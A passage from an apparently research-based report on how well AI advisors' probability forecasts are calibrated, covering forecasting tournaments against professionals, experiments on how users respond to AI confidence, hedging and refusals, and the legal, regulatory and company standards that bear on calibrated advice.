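Here ln is the natural logarithm. The score is zero if the teams agree, positive if the bots did better and negative if the professionals did. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 60%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or −29. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or +69. The professionals lose more when they are wrong than they gain when they are right, because their forecast was more confident. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honest forecasts and combines calibration and discrimination in one number.

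Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores since 2024. The last column converts each of them back into a ratio of probabilities, so 82% means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it:

| Round | Bot team's score per question | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
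| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The same calculation gives a margin of error of about six points either way, so one side could still have a modest advantage, but not plausibly one as large as the professionals' lead in early 2025. Another comparison from that period, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025), also found leading models well behind expert forecasters on 464 Metaculus questions, although the models already had better Brier scores than the site's ordinary users.

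The design meets most of the requirements for a fair test. In the spring round, described in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), professionals and bots answered the same 99 questions, drawn mostly at random from the bots' larger set. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so lucky guesses on the shared questions could not earn a bot a place on the team. The site rejected the bots' very worst numerical forecasts instead of penalizing them, which slightly favoured the bots.

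### What an ordinary user gets

A person who asks a chatbot for advice doesn't get the combined forecast of ten specialized bots. When Wilson ranked everyone individually for summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Metaculus also runs its own simple bots, which give different language models the same instructions and a summary of the news, then combine five forecasts from each. These are closer to what a careful user could do at home. The best one in spring used GPT-5.1 and finished 18th of 173. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question when set to reason at length and 4.6 at its standard setting. Longer reasoning also helped in all seven other pairs Metaculus tested. Nine of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4,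 a newer model.

The gap between general models and the specialized systems may not last. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind as of November.

### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that no AI system had won it before. Metaculus does not let bots win prizes in the contest, so people had more reason to try hard.

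Winning the Cup is limited evidence of skill because it has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard on August 20, when a bot called laertes led the best human by 40 points, or less than one point per question. In the spring bot tournament, Metaculus could not reliably separate the top ten bots even after nearly 300 questions, although their averages differed by almost six points. Bots held five of the top ten places in the Cup that day, which is stronger evidence because they are unlikely all to have been lucky. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these bots, but had written a year earlier that AI systems could not compete with the best human forecasters.

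A third comparison has more serious problems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the top performers from the Good Judgment Project and its successors. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answered, so the institute had to estimate how the two groups would have compared on the same questions. It plans to collect new human forecasts.

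Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, argues that AI systems that follow betting markets will overreact to news whenever the markets do. It describes a question about the US central bank on which its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts while the bank itself gave no signal, and were right. It also says AI systems have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

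### How far do these questions resemble advice?

Tournament questions resemble a client's questions in some important ways. In both cases, nobody knows the answer yet, the forecaster has to weigh the base rate against the details, and an overconfident probability has consequences.

Tournament organisers do much of an advisor's work in advance. Metaculus gives its own bots the question, a paragraph of background, the exact conditions for a "yes" and a long summary of the news. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly. A client who types "will I win my case?" supplies almost none of this, and a news search won't show whether her neighbour is willing to settle a dispute over a fence. Good forecasts about oil prices and elections therefore don't show that a system will ask her the right questions.

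Good Judgment objects that Metaculus's tournament questions are all short-term, whereas a patient may want to know about the next five years. Human forecasters become more overconfident the further ahead they predict, and a tie between humans and AI systems over a few months can't show whether AI systems do too.

Advice also often requires a separate forecast for each of the client's options. Alexander lists these conditional forecasts among the tasks where nobody yet knows whether AI systems keep their advantage.

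## How do people respond to an AI advisor's confidence or doubt?

People often follow an AI advisor's answers even when those answers are wrong, and they seldom learn to stop unless someone soon tells them the right answers. Signs of doubt usually make people trust and follow the advisor less, but do much less to improve their final decisions, because people who doubt the advice may have no better information to use.

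### Trust, reliance and the final decision

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards an advisor, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. A patient may say she distrusts a chatbot and still take the dose it suggests. People rely too much on an advisor when they follow wrong advice, and too little when they reject advice that would have improved their decision.

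An AI advisor's hedges, however informative, improve a user's decisions only if she has a better source for the answers she doubts. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 55 of its 60 firm answers and 15 of its 40 hedged answers right. A user who follows every answer gets 70 right. If she rejects the hedged answers and guesses instead, with a 35% chance of being right each time, she gets 55 + 14 = 69 on average. If she takes those 40 questions to an expert who is right 90% of the time, she gets 55 + 36 = 91 on average.

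### When an answer is always available

Someone who doesn't know an answer can also abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested whether AI changes that choice. Participants were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer. Some could consult the language model Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong. In three of the experiments, the researchers also paid some participants for accuracy.

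The table shows how often people abstained, first without AI and then with it:

| Experiment | No payment for accuracy | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2: same, with confidence ratings | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3: same, with payment reminders | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

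Among unpaid participants, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while those with AI got only 9.2% right despite answering more questions. Some of the people with AI must therefore have given up correct answers for the model's wrong ones.

Participants with AI also became much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants without AI were 30% confident on average and right 28% of the time, so they were close to perfectly calibrated overall. Those with AI were 76% confident and right 10% of the time. Among paid participants, AI nearly doubled confidence, from 38% to 74%.

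Paid participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining, so answering made sense only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Payment led people to consult the AI less often, and raised the accuracy of those who had access to it from 7–11% to 14–17%. But they still rarely abstained. Judging by the averages in the second experiment, paid participants lost about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and about 8 cents without it. Larger stakes might have made them more careful.

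The advice was nearly always wrong, so the experiments clearly show how much harm wrong advice can do. They can't show whether people rely on AI too much in general, because the researchers chose questions the model would get wrong and participants didn't know this. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest question correctly. If an advisor is right 90% of the time, people will usually do better by following it than by saying "I don't know." The experiments also didn't vary how confident the AI sounded, so they don't show whether more people would have abstained if it had hedged.

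### Labels that show confidence

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health (79%) or legal matters (77%). But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

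The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw a label of high or low confidence, some saw 85% or 30%, and others saw sources, sources with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator at all. They rated how accurate the answer seemed from 1 to 5:

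| Answers compared | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence / low confidence | 3.77 / 3.62 |
| Actually right / actually wrong | 3.77 / 3.62 |

The confidence shown with an answer affected people's ratings as much as whether the answer was true, but neither had much effect. Even answers marked as low confidence scored well above the midpoint of 3. People initially trusted answers with plain labels slightly more than those with percentages, but many of the differences between answers with and without a confidence indicator were too small to distinguish from chance.

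Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. This is partly expected, because nobody needs an estimate of whether an answer is right after seeing the solution. But the level of confidence should still affect how they judge the chatbot, since one that showed 30% confidence had warned them of a likely mistake, unlike one that showed 85%. Trust did fall somewhat more after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, though it had also started higher.

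Each person saw only one answer and made no decision based on it, so the experiment measured first impressions. It can't show whether people would learn to use a reliable label over time.

Another problem is that people disagree about what "85% confident" means. In interviews with eight users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% can therefore mislead a user who doesn't read it as the chance that the answer is right.

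### What models know and what users think they know

A model's internal probabilities can contain useful information that its explanations don't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using the older models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

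The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for the participants' estimates and 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also had the models begin explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This simulates an AI system that hedges when it should, though nobody in the study used such a system throughout.

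Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and the matched wording did not make those choices more accurate, even though it improved their estimates. Across these experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. They were like the user who rejects hedged answers and guesses instead. Knowing which answers to doubt might have helped them much more if they could have asked an expert.

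### Numbers, hedges and first-person doubt

Small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases, in what Steyvers and colleagues describe as a simulated trivia task:

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
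| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is hard to believe. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of that gap may be chance. The gap between "I'm not sure" and "I am certain" is much larger, too large to be chance.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which "I'm not sure, but..." also reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. People also gave human advisors lower ratings for saying "I am not sure". A lower rating hurts the advisor's business, but it may help the client if the advice really is doubtful.

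Newer experiments suggest that hedging can reduce overreliance on AI advice. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept moves an AI system suggested. Hedging made the system seem 27 points less confident and reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, although the drop in acceptance was only just statistically significant.

A warning can also make people reject good advice. In an experiment cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. Marking uncertain relationships within the answer led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they may have treated these markings as a substitute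 for checking.

People are also more confident in their own decisions when an AI system is more certain. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system was very certain and 5.6 when it was not. The effect is small, but it means an overconfident advisor can make its users overconfident too.

### When the AI declines to answer

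Users dislike abstention even more than errors. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions with answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some right and others deliberately false. The system refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group.

People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5. When there were only two refusals, adding a reason such as "I found conflicting information" raised the score to 1.9. When there were four, adding a reason made no clear difference.

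Saying "I don't know" to some questions also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate to participants. A developer who trains a model to maximize user satisfaction may therefore teach it to guess. However, participants did not choose the questions or act on the answers, and someone who has lost money by following a false answer might feel differently about refusals.

Abstention may help with people who rely on AI too little. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions with advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group always got advice. The other group learned that the system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it then withheld advice on two decisions, which the researchers picked at random. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where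 the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option:

| | Always advised | Sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. The researchers think constant advice tires people who trust their own judgment, because they have to keep weighing it against their own view.

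Another possible explanation is that needless advice put confident people off. In cases where one group got no advice, the other was advised to pick a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Switching between two good options doesn't improve a decision, so higher acceptance is not in itself a benefit, though exploratory results suggest that the confident group did make somewhat better choices.

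People's confidence in their own answer also affects whether they take the AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a reasoning task in which people who were least sure of their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure. This is sensible if they are well calibrated, but an overconfident person will reject advice she needs.

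### Can users learn how reliable an AI system is?

People can learn from experience if they quickly find out which answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. On the first four questions, the researchers made the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They then measured how often it won students over on the fifth:

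| Fifth question | Model right on all four | Model wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, learned the answers | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, did not learn the answers | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right, did not learn the answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The small difference in the last row could be due to chance. Even with feedback, 61% of unsure students followed a model that had been wrong every time.

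The third row also shows that a model with a good record, though worth listening to, can mislead people. These students had been about 95% sure of a correct answer, but two-thirds of them gave it up after a model with a perfect record argued against it. Much of the model's influence came from its arguments. It persuaded 42% of the sure students when they could talk to it, but 17% when it just stated an answer.

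People's stated views of the model did not always match how much they relied on it. Unsure students who got no feedback noticed that the worst model had been wrong more often than the best one, but followed both equally. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) likewise warns that feedback may change what people say they believe about an AI system without changing how much they rely on it. Asking users whether they trust a chatbot is therefore a poor way to find out whether they use it well.

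People can also learn to correct for an AI system that overstates its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI system's confidence in 50 answers. For each answer, participants guessed whether the system was right and immediately found out if it was. When the system was overconfident, their guesses improved from 55% correct for the first ten answers to 87% for the last ten.

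Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation that converts the system's stated confidence, c, into the chance of being right that the user perceives, v:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the user's general trust in the system, and w is how strongly she responds to changes in its confidence. As people used the overconfident system, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. A typical user would have treated a stated 60% as about 70% at the start and about 32% by the end.

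This was unusually easy to learn because the system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect user could have judged 97% of them correctly. A real model's confidence may be much less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had uniformly high confidence on financial documents, so a user could learn to discount all its answers, but not which ones to doubt. Li and Steyvers also note that learning would probably be harder with late feedback or none, which is what someone asking about a lawsuit or a pension would get.

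When the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other groups. Users can adjust for an advisor that exaggerates its confidence, but many can't adjust when the signal is reversed.

### Does frequent hedging teach people to ignore it?

Frequent hedging probably loses its effect, at least when the hedges carry little information, but the evidence is indirect. If an AI system attaches the same warning to every answer, c in the equation never changes, and the user has no reason to doubt one answer more than another. If it hedges on half its answers and 95% of those are right, a user who checks them will find no error 19 times out of 20. She may reasonably stop checking, and then miss the answers that are wrong.

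Hospitals have a similar problem with software that alerts doctors to possible errors. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research showing that doctors accept far fewer recommendations when they receive too many. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, explaining refusals also stopped helping when refusals became more common. But that study measured satisfaction in a single session and did not test whether people began to ignore warnings.

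Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to use an AI advisor that hedges on either 10% or 50% of its answers, then recording over several weeks how often they check the hedged answers before acting. They would also need to record how often those answers were wrong, because ignoring a hedge is a mistake only if hedged answers are wrong often enough to be worth checking.

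## What do law, professional rules and developers' policies already require?

Lawyers and doctors must be honest with clients about prospects and risks, but none of the main duties described here requires them to record their forecasts or check how often they come true. US intelligence analysts have the most specific rule, which ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU will require makers of some AI systems to declare how accurate those systems are, but the rule doesn't mention calibration. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models should express uncertainty, and both test how well the models follow the companies' written policies.

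### Lawyers

Nearly every state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions, and the official comment says that in litigation this includes the "prospects of success". Rule 2.1 requires "candid advice". A lawyer who believes that a client has a 40% chance of winning breaks that rule by telling her 70% to keep her business. An estimate that the lawyer sincerely believes does not break the rule, no matter how often clients given that estimate lose.

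Another rule covers what lawyers say about their own services. The version published by the New Hampshire Judicial Branch bans statements "likely to create an unjustified expectation about results the lawyer can achieve". The American Bar Association cut that wording from its own rule in 2002, but the law firm Stinson notes that the official comments still include the idea. An overconfident forecast seems to fit the description. But to prove that a forecast was overconfident, a disciplinary body would need to know the client's true chance of winning, which one lost case doesn't reveal.

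The comments also affect lawyers who want to advertise a good record. According to the Ohio State Bar Association's text, even a truthful list of past successes can mislead people into expecting the same result. A lawyer who won 80% of her cases may have accepted only strong ones. A calibration record is less open to this objection because it compares each result with the chance of success she gave that client.

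### Doctors

American doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment before the patients consent to it. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1972. A surgeon had operated on a 19-year-old's back without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and the young man lost the use of his legs and only partly recovered. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it important in deciding about treatment. Some states follow this test, while others use a test based on what a competent doctor would have disclosed.

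A doctor must disclose even a small risk if the harm is grave enough, such as a 1% risk of paralysis. But she can usually meet this duty with a figure from published research, without checking how accurate her own predictions have been.

The law requires less disclosure of survival forecasts. In *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), the family of a man who died of pancreatic cancer complained that his doctors had never told him how few such patients survive. California's Supreme Court declined to rule that doctors must always disclose statistics on life expectancy. The hospice doctors who would have given no figure to 23% of their patients may therefore have been within the law, at least in California.

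### Intelligence analysts

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress ordered regular reviews of intelligence reports. According to the National Intelligence University, reviewers must check whether reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments".

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the detailed rules. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of words:

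| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which here means the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst with excellent sources can still conclude that an event has an even chance of happening. Analysts may not put "high confidence" and "unlikely" in the same sentence, because readers could confuse confidence with likelihood. Under the directive, they also should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

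A shared scale reduces the confusion that vague words cause, but its ranges are too wide for some decisions. The plaintiff with the $60,000 offer, for example, needs to know whether her chance of winning is above 70%. If her lawyer called a win "likely" on this scale, her average result at trial, after costs, could be anywhere from $45,000 to $70,000.

The directive makes scoring possible but does not require anyone to record which "likely" events happened, as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian unit. It does require agencies to review their reports against the standards and ODNI to prepare findings for Congress.

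Analysts may not use the scale much either. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. The writer uses "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30%. That phrase isn't on the official scale, and the range overlaps three of its bands.

### Why a wrong forecast seldom creates liability

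A client who loses money through bad advice can sue for negligence. In most lines of work, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. For doctors and lawyers, it decides whether they departed from the customary practice of competent members of their profession.

*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that without the customary standard, jurors would find it too easy to blame professionals for bad outcomes that are statistically inevitable. Even a perfectly calibrated lawyer has clients who lose, and juries in malpractice cases see only those clients. Under the customary standard, jurors can't second-guess whether the custom is reasonable. Experts normally have to testify to what the custom is, and it can include methods that only a minority of the profession accepts.

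The client must also prove that the advice caused her loss. Suppose the plaintiff was told her chance of winning was 81% when it was 63%, refused the $60,000 settlement offer and lost at trial. She would have to show that any competent lawyer would have put her chance below 70%, and that she would then have settled. Experts could easily disagree about whether her chance was 63% or 75%. She would have a much stronger claim if her lawyer had missed a filing deadline or never read the file.

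The customary standard can also protect a whole profession's bad habits. Civil plaintiffs' lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study were overconfident by 13 points on average, so an overconfident forecast may be customary. Choi accepts that a profession may expect less of its members than a jury would. Some legal scholars think courts are already moving towards ordinary reasonable care, which would let a jury find that a common practice is careless.

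### Should AI developers have a professional standard?

Choi applies the same reasoning to the people who build AI models. He argues that the customary standard is justified when practitioners must rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, when even competent practitioners have bad outcomes, and when society needs the service anyway.

AI development meets these conditions only in part. Developers choose a model's structure and settings largely by trial and error, though mostly from a narrow range of options that have worked before. Harmful errors are unavoidable because a model only approximates the world. But in 2024 Choi didn't think AI services had become essential in the way medicine and law are.

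He therefore recommends strict liability for now, which would make builders pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had been careful. His precedent is early aviation, which an influential 1938 summary of American law classed as "ultrahazardous" because aircraft were hard to control, crashes were serious and air travel was not yet common or essential. As AI becomes part of everyday life, Choi expects courts to move to ordinary reasonable care where experts can agree on standards, and to the professional standard where they can't.

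Whether AI advice is essential depends partly on the client. A patient with a good doctor can do without a chatbot, but a tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have no other advisor.

There is less reason to defer to professional judgment about an AI system's calibration than about a lawyer's. It may take more than a decade of a lawyer's forecasts to reveal a 10-point error, while a developer can test a model on thousands of questions in a day. Choi says such testing could provide objective evidence of how careful a developer was, but warns that systems often perform worse in real use than in tests.

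Strict liability would be hard to apply to forecasts. If a developer had to compensate every client who lost after being given an 80% chance of success, it would pay one in five of them even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Its cheapest response might be to make the model give lower probabilities or refuse to answer.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 15*, these systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. Under *Article 13*, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, help users interpret the output.

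Neither article mentions calibration. If a system performed as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Sánchez's easier test, its provider could truthfully declare 83% accuracy even though the system showed an average confidence of 98%. A regulator might argue that nobody can interpret the 98% without knowing how well calibrated it is, but the text doesn't settle this. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from a European think tank, explains that general criteria are hard to write because the law covers so many techniques and uses.

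The instructions are also written for deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. A patient may never see them.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as helping judges, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

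Many AI advisors may never fall under the high-risk rules. In its guidance on the *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission classes as high-risk a tool that suggests to judges how the law applies to a case, but not a chatbot on a court website that explains deadlines and procedures. The justice category covers courts and alternative dispute resolution, so it does not seem to include a chatbot that estimates a private client's chance of winning. An app that recommends a political party based on a voter's views is high-risk.

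Providers can't always avoid the rules with a disclaimer. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) quotes draft EU guidance under which excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the product's overall presentation promotes them.

### Medical devices and US state law

The EU's medical-device rules require manufacturers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of their accuracy. Those limits describe the device's general performance, not necessarily the probability that a particular patient's result is right. US federal law exempts some software that advises doctors from medical-device regulation if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor who can check the reasoning may still not know how often the software's confident recommendations are right.

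Since January 2025, California law has required clinics and hospitals to tell patients when a message about their health was written by generative AI, and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has reviewed are exempt. The law does not require clinics and hospitals to say how reliable the advice is.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic tests how well models follow the constitution, and it counts calibration as part of honesty in these tests. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, defines calibration in the tests as "expressing appropriate uncertainty; not guessing when confidence is low". A model could meet this definition by expressing its uncertainty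 in words, without ever stating a probability.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". The February 2025 version included the rule "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That rule was a guideline, a default that context or other instructions could override. Another rule was to provide information without giving regulated advice.

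The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking doesn't tell a model how sure it should be before it drops the hedge. Suppose the outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and p is the chance of being right. The average scores are:

Confident answer: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

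Hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The model should never hedge under these scores, because a confident answer scores higher when p is above 50% and not answering scores best when p is below 50%. If a confident wrong answer loses four points instead of two, the model should hedge when p is between 50% and 75%. The same ranking can therefore produce a model that never hedges or one that hedges often, depending on the point values.

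Both companies measure how well their models follow these documents. hugobowne's *Constitutional Adherence* describes Anthropic's method. An AI investigator creates situations in which a model following the constitution would act differently from a generally well-behaved model, and each transcript gets a score from −3 to +3. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 follows the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and makes up fewer facts, but is slightly more often too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presents a set of OpenAI tests for how well models follow the Model Spec.

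Such scores can't replace a calibration curve, because a model could sound suitably unsure in every transcript while its "90%" answers were right only 70% of the time. Developers can publish such curves, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023. Its curves, based on multiple-choice exam questions, showed that the model was well calibrated before its final stages of training and much less so afterwards.

These policies are voluntary, but Choi's analysis suggests they could gain legal force if courts treated AI developers as professionals, because courts would then enforce the customs of the field. A developer that didn't check its models' calibration could be liable if most others did, but probably wouldn't be if hardly any did.

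## What standard of calibration should AI advisors meet?

The most defensible standard is a limit on calibration error that gets stricter as the stakes rise, checked against a published record for each kind of advice. The record should also show that the AI system does better than giving everyone the base rate. Matching the typical professional is too low a target, and matching the best forecasters is realistic only where someone collects the outcomes. The laws and company policies in the previous section require none of this.

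### Matching the typical professional

The simplest standard would require an AI advisor to be at least as well calibrated as the people who now give the same advice. Legal scholars have proposed similar tests for self-driving cars. Choi cites Mark Geistfeld's suggestion that there should be no liability if the cars are at least twice as safe as human drivers.

For legal advice, this standard would allow an AI system to be overconfident by seven points on average, and by 18 points when it was most confident about a civil case, which is enough to make its settlement advice wrong.

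The standard would also vary oddly between fields. An AI system would have to be almost perfect at estimating whether palliative care patients will live another 30 days, because the doctors in Stone and colleagues' study were within two points on average. But it could tell a healthy woman that she had a 5% chance of breast cancer, about 20 times too high, and still match the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study. There is too little evidence to say what the standard would be for personal financial advice.

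The best argument for a low standard is that many people who ask an AI system for advice have no professional to ask. Suppose it costs $2,000 to sue for $10,000, win or lose, so suing makes sense if the chance of winning is above 20%. One person has a 50% chance and another has 15%, and both would drop their claims without advice. An AI advisor that is 15 points overconfident tells them 65% and 30%, so both sue. The first gains $3,000 on average and the second loses $500. Together they gain $2,500 on average, compared with nothing if they had no advisor.

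This is a good reason to let an imperfect advisor operate, but not to leave its probabilities 15 points too high. If the error is consistent, the provider can subtract 15 points without withholding advice from anyone. The person with the weak claim would then hear 15% and save $500. Until a provider has enough results to make this correction, its system can explain the law and ask useful questions without giving a probability.

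### Matching the best forecasters

A stricter standard would be to match the best-calibrated human forecasters. The US National Weather Service's rain probabilities are within a few percentage points of how often it rains, and the trained teams in the Good Judgment Project were overconfident by less than one percentage point.

Legal advice can fairly be held to the same standard of calibration as weather forecasting, even though lawsuits are harder to predict. Difficulty mainly limits discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely wins from likely losses. An AI system that knows little about a lawsuit can stay calibrated by keeping its probabilities close to the base rate, as weather forecasters do when they look further ahead.

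*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated. An advisor who uses twenty different probabilities has more figures to get right than one who only ever says 40% or 80%, and fewer results to check each figure against.

AI systems can already match very good forecasters on some public questions, as the Metaculus tournaments showed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that another system forecast about as well as superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, that system did slightly worse than the market consensus, but its forecasts combined with the market's were better than the market's alone. Developers can also correct a system's probabilities after it makes them, and *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* lists this among the steps that improve forecasting bots.

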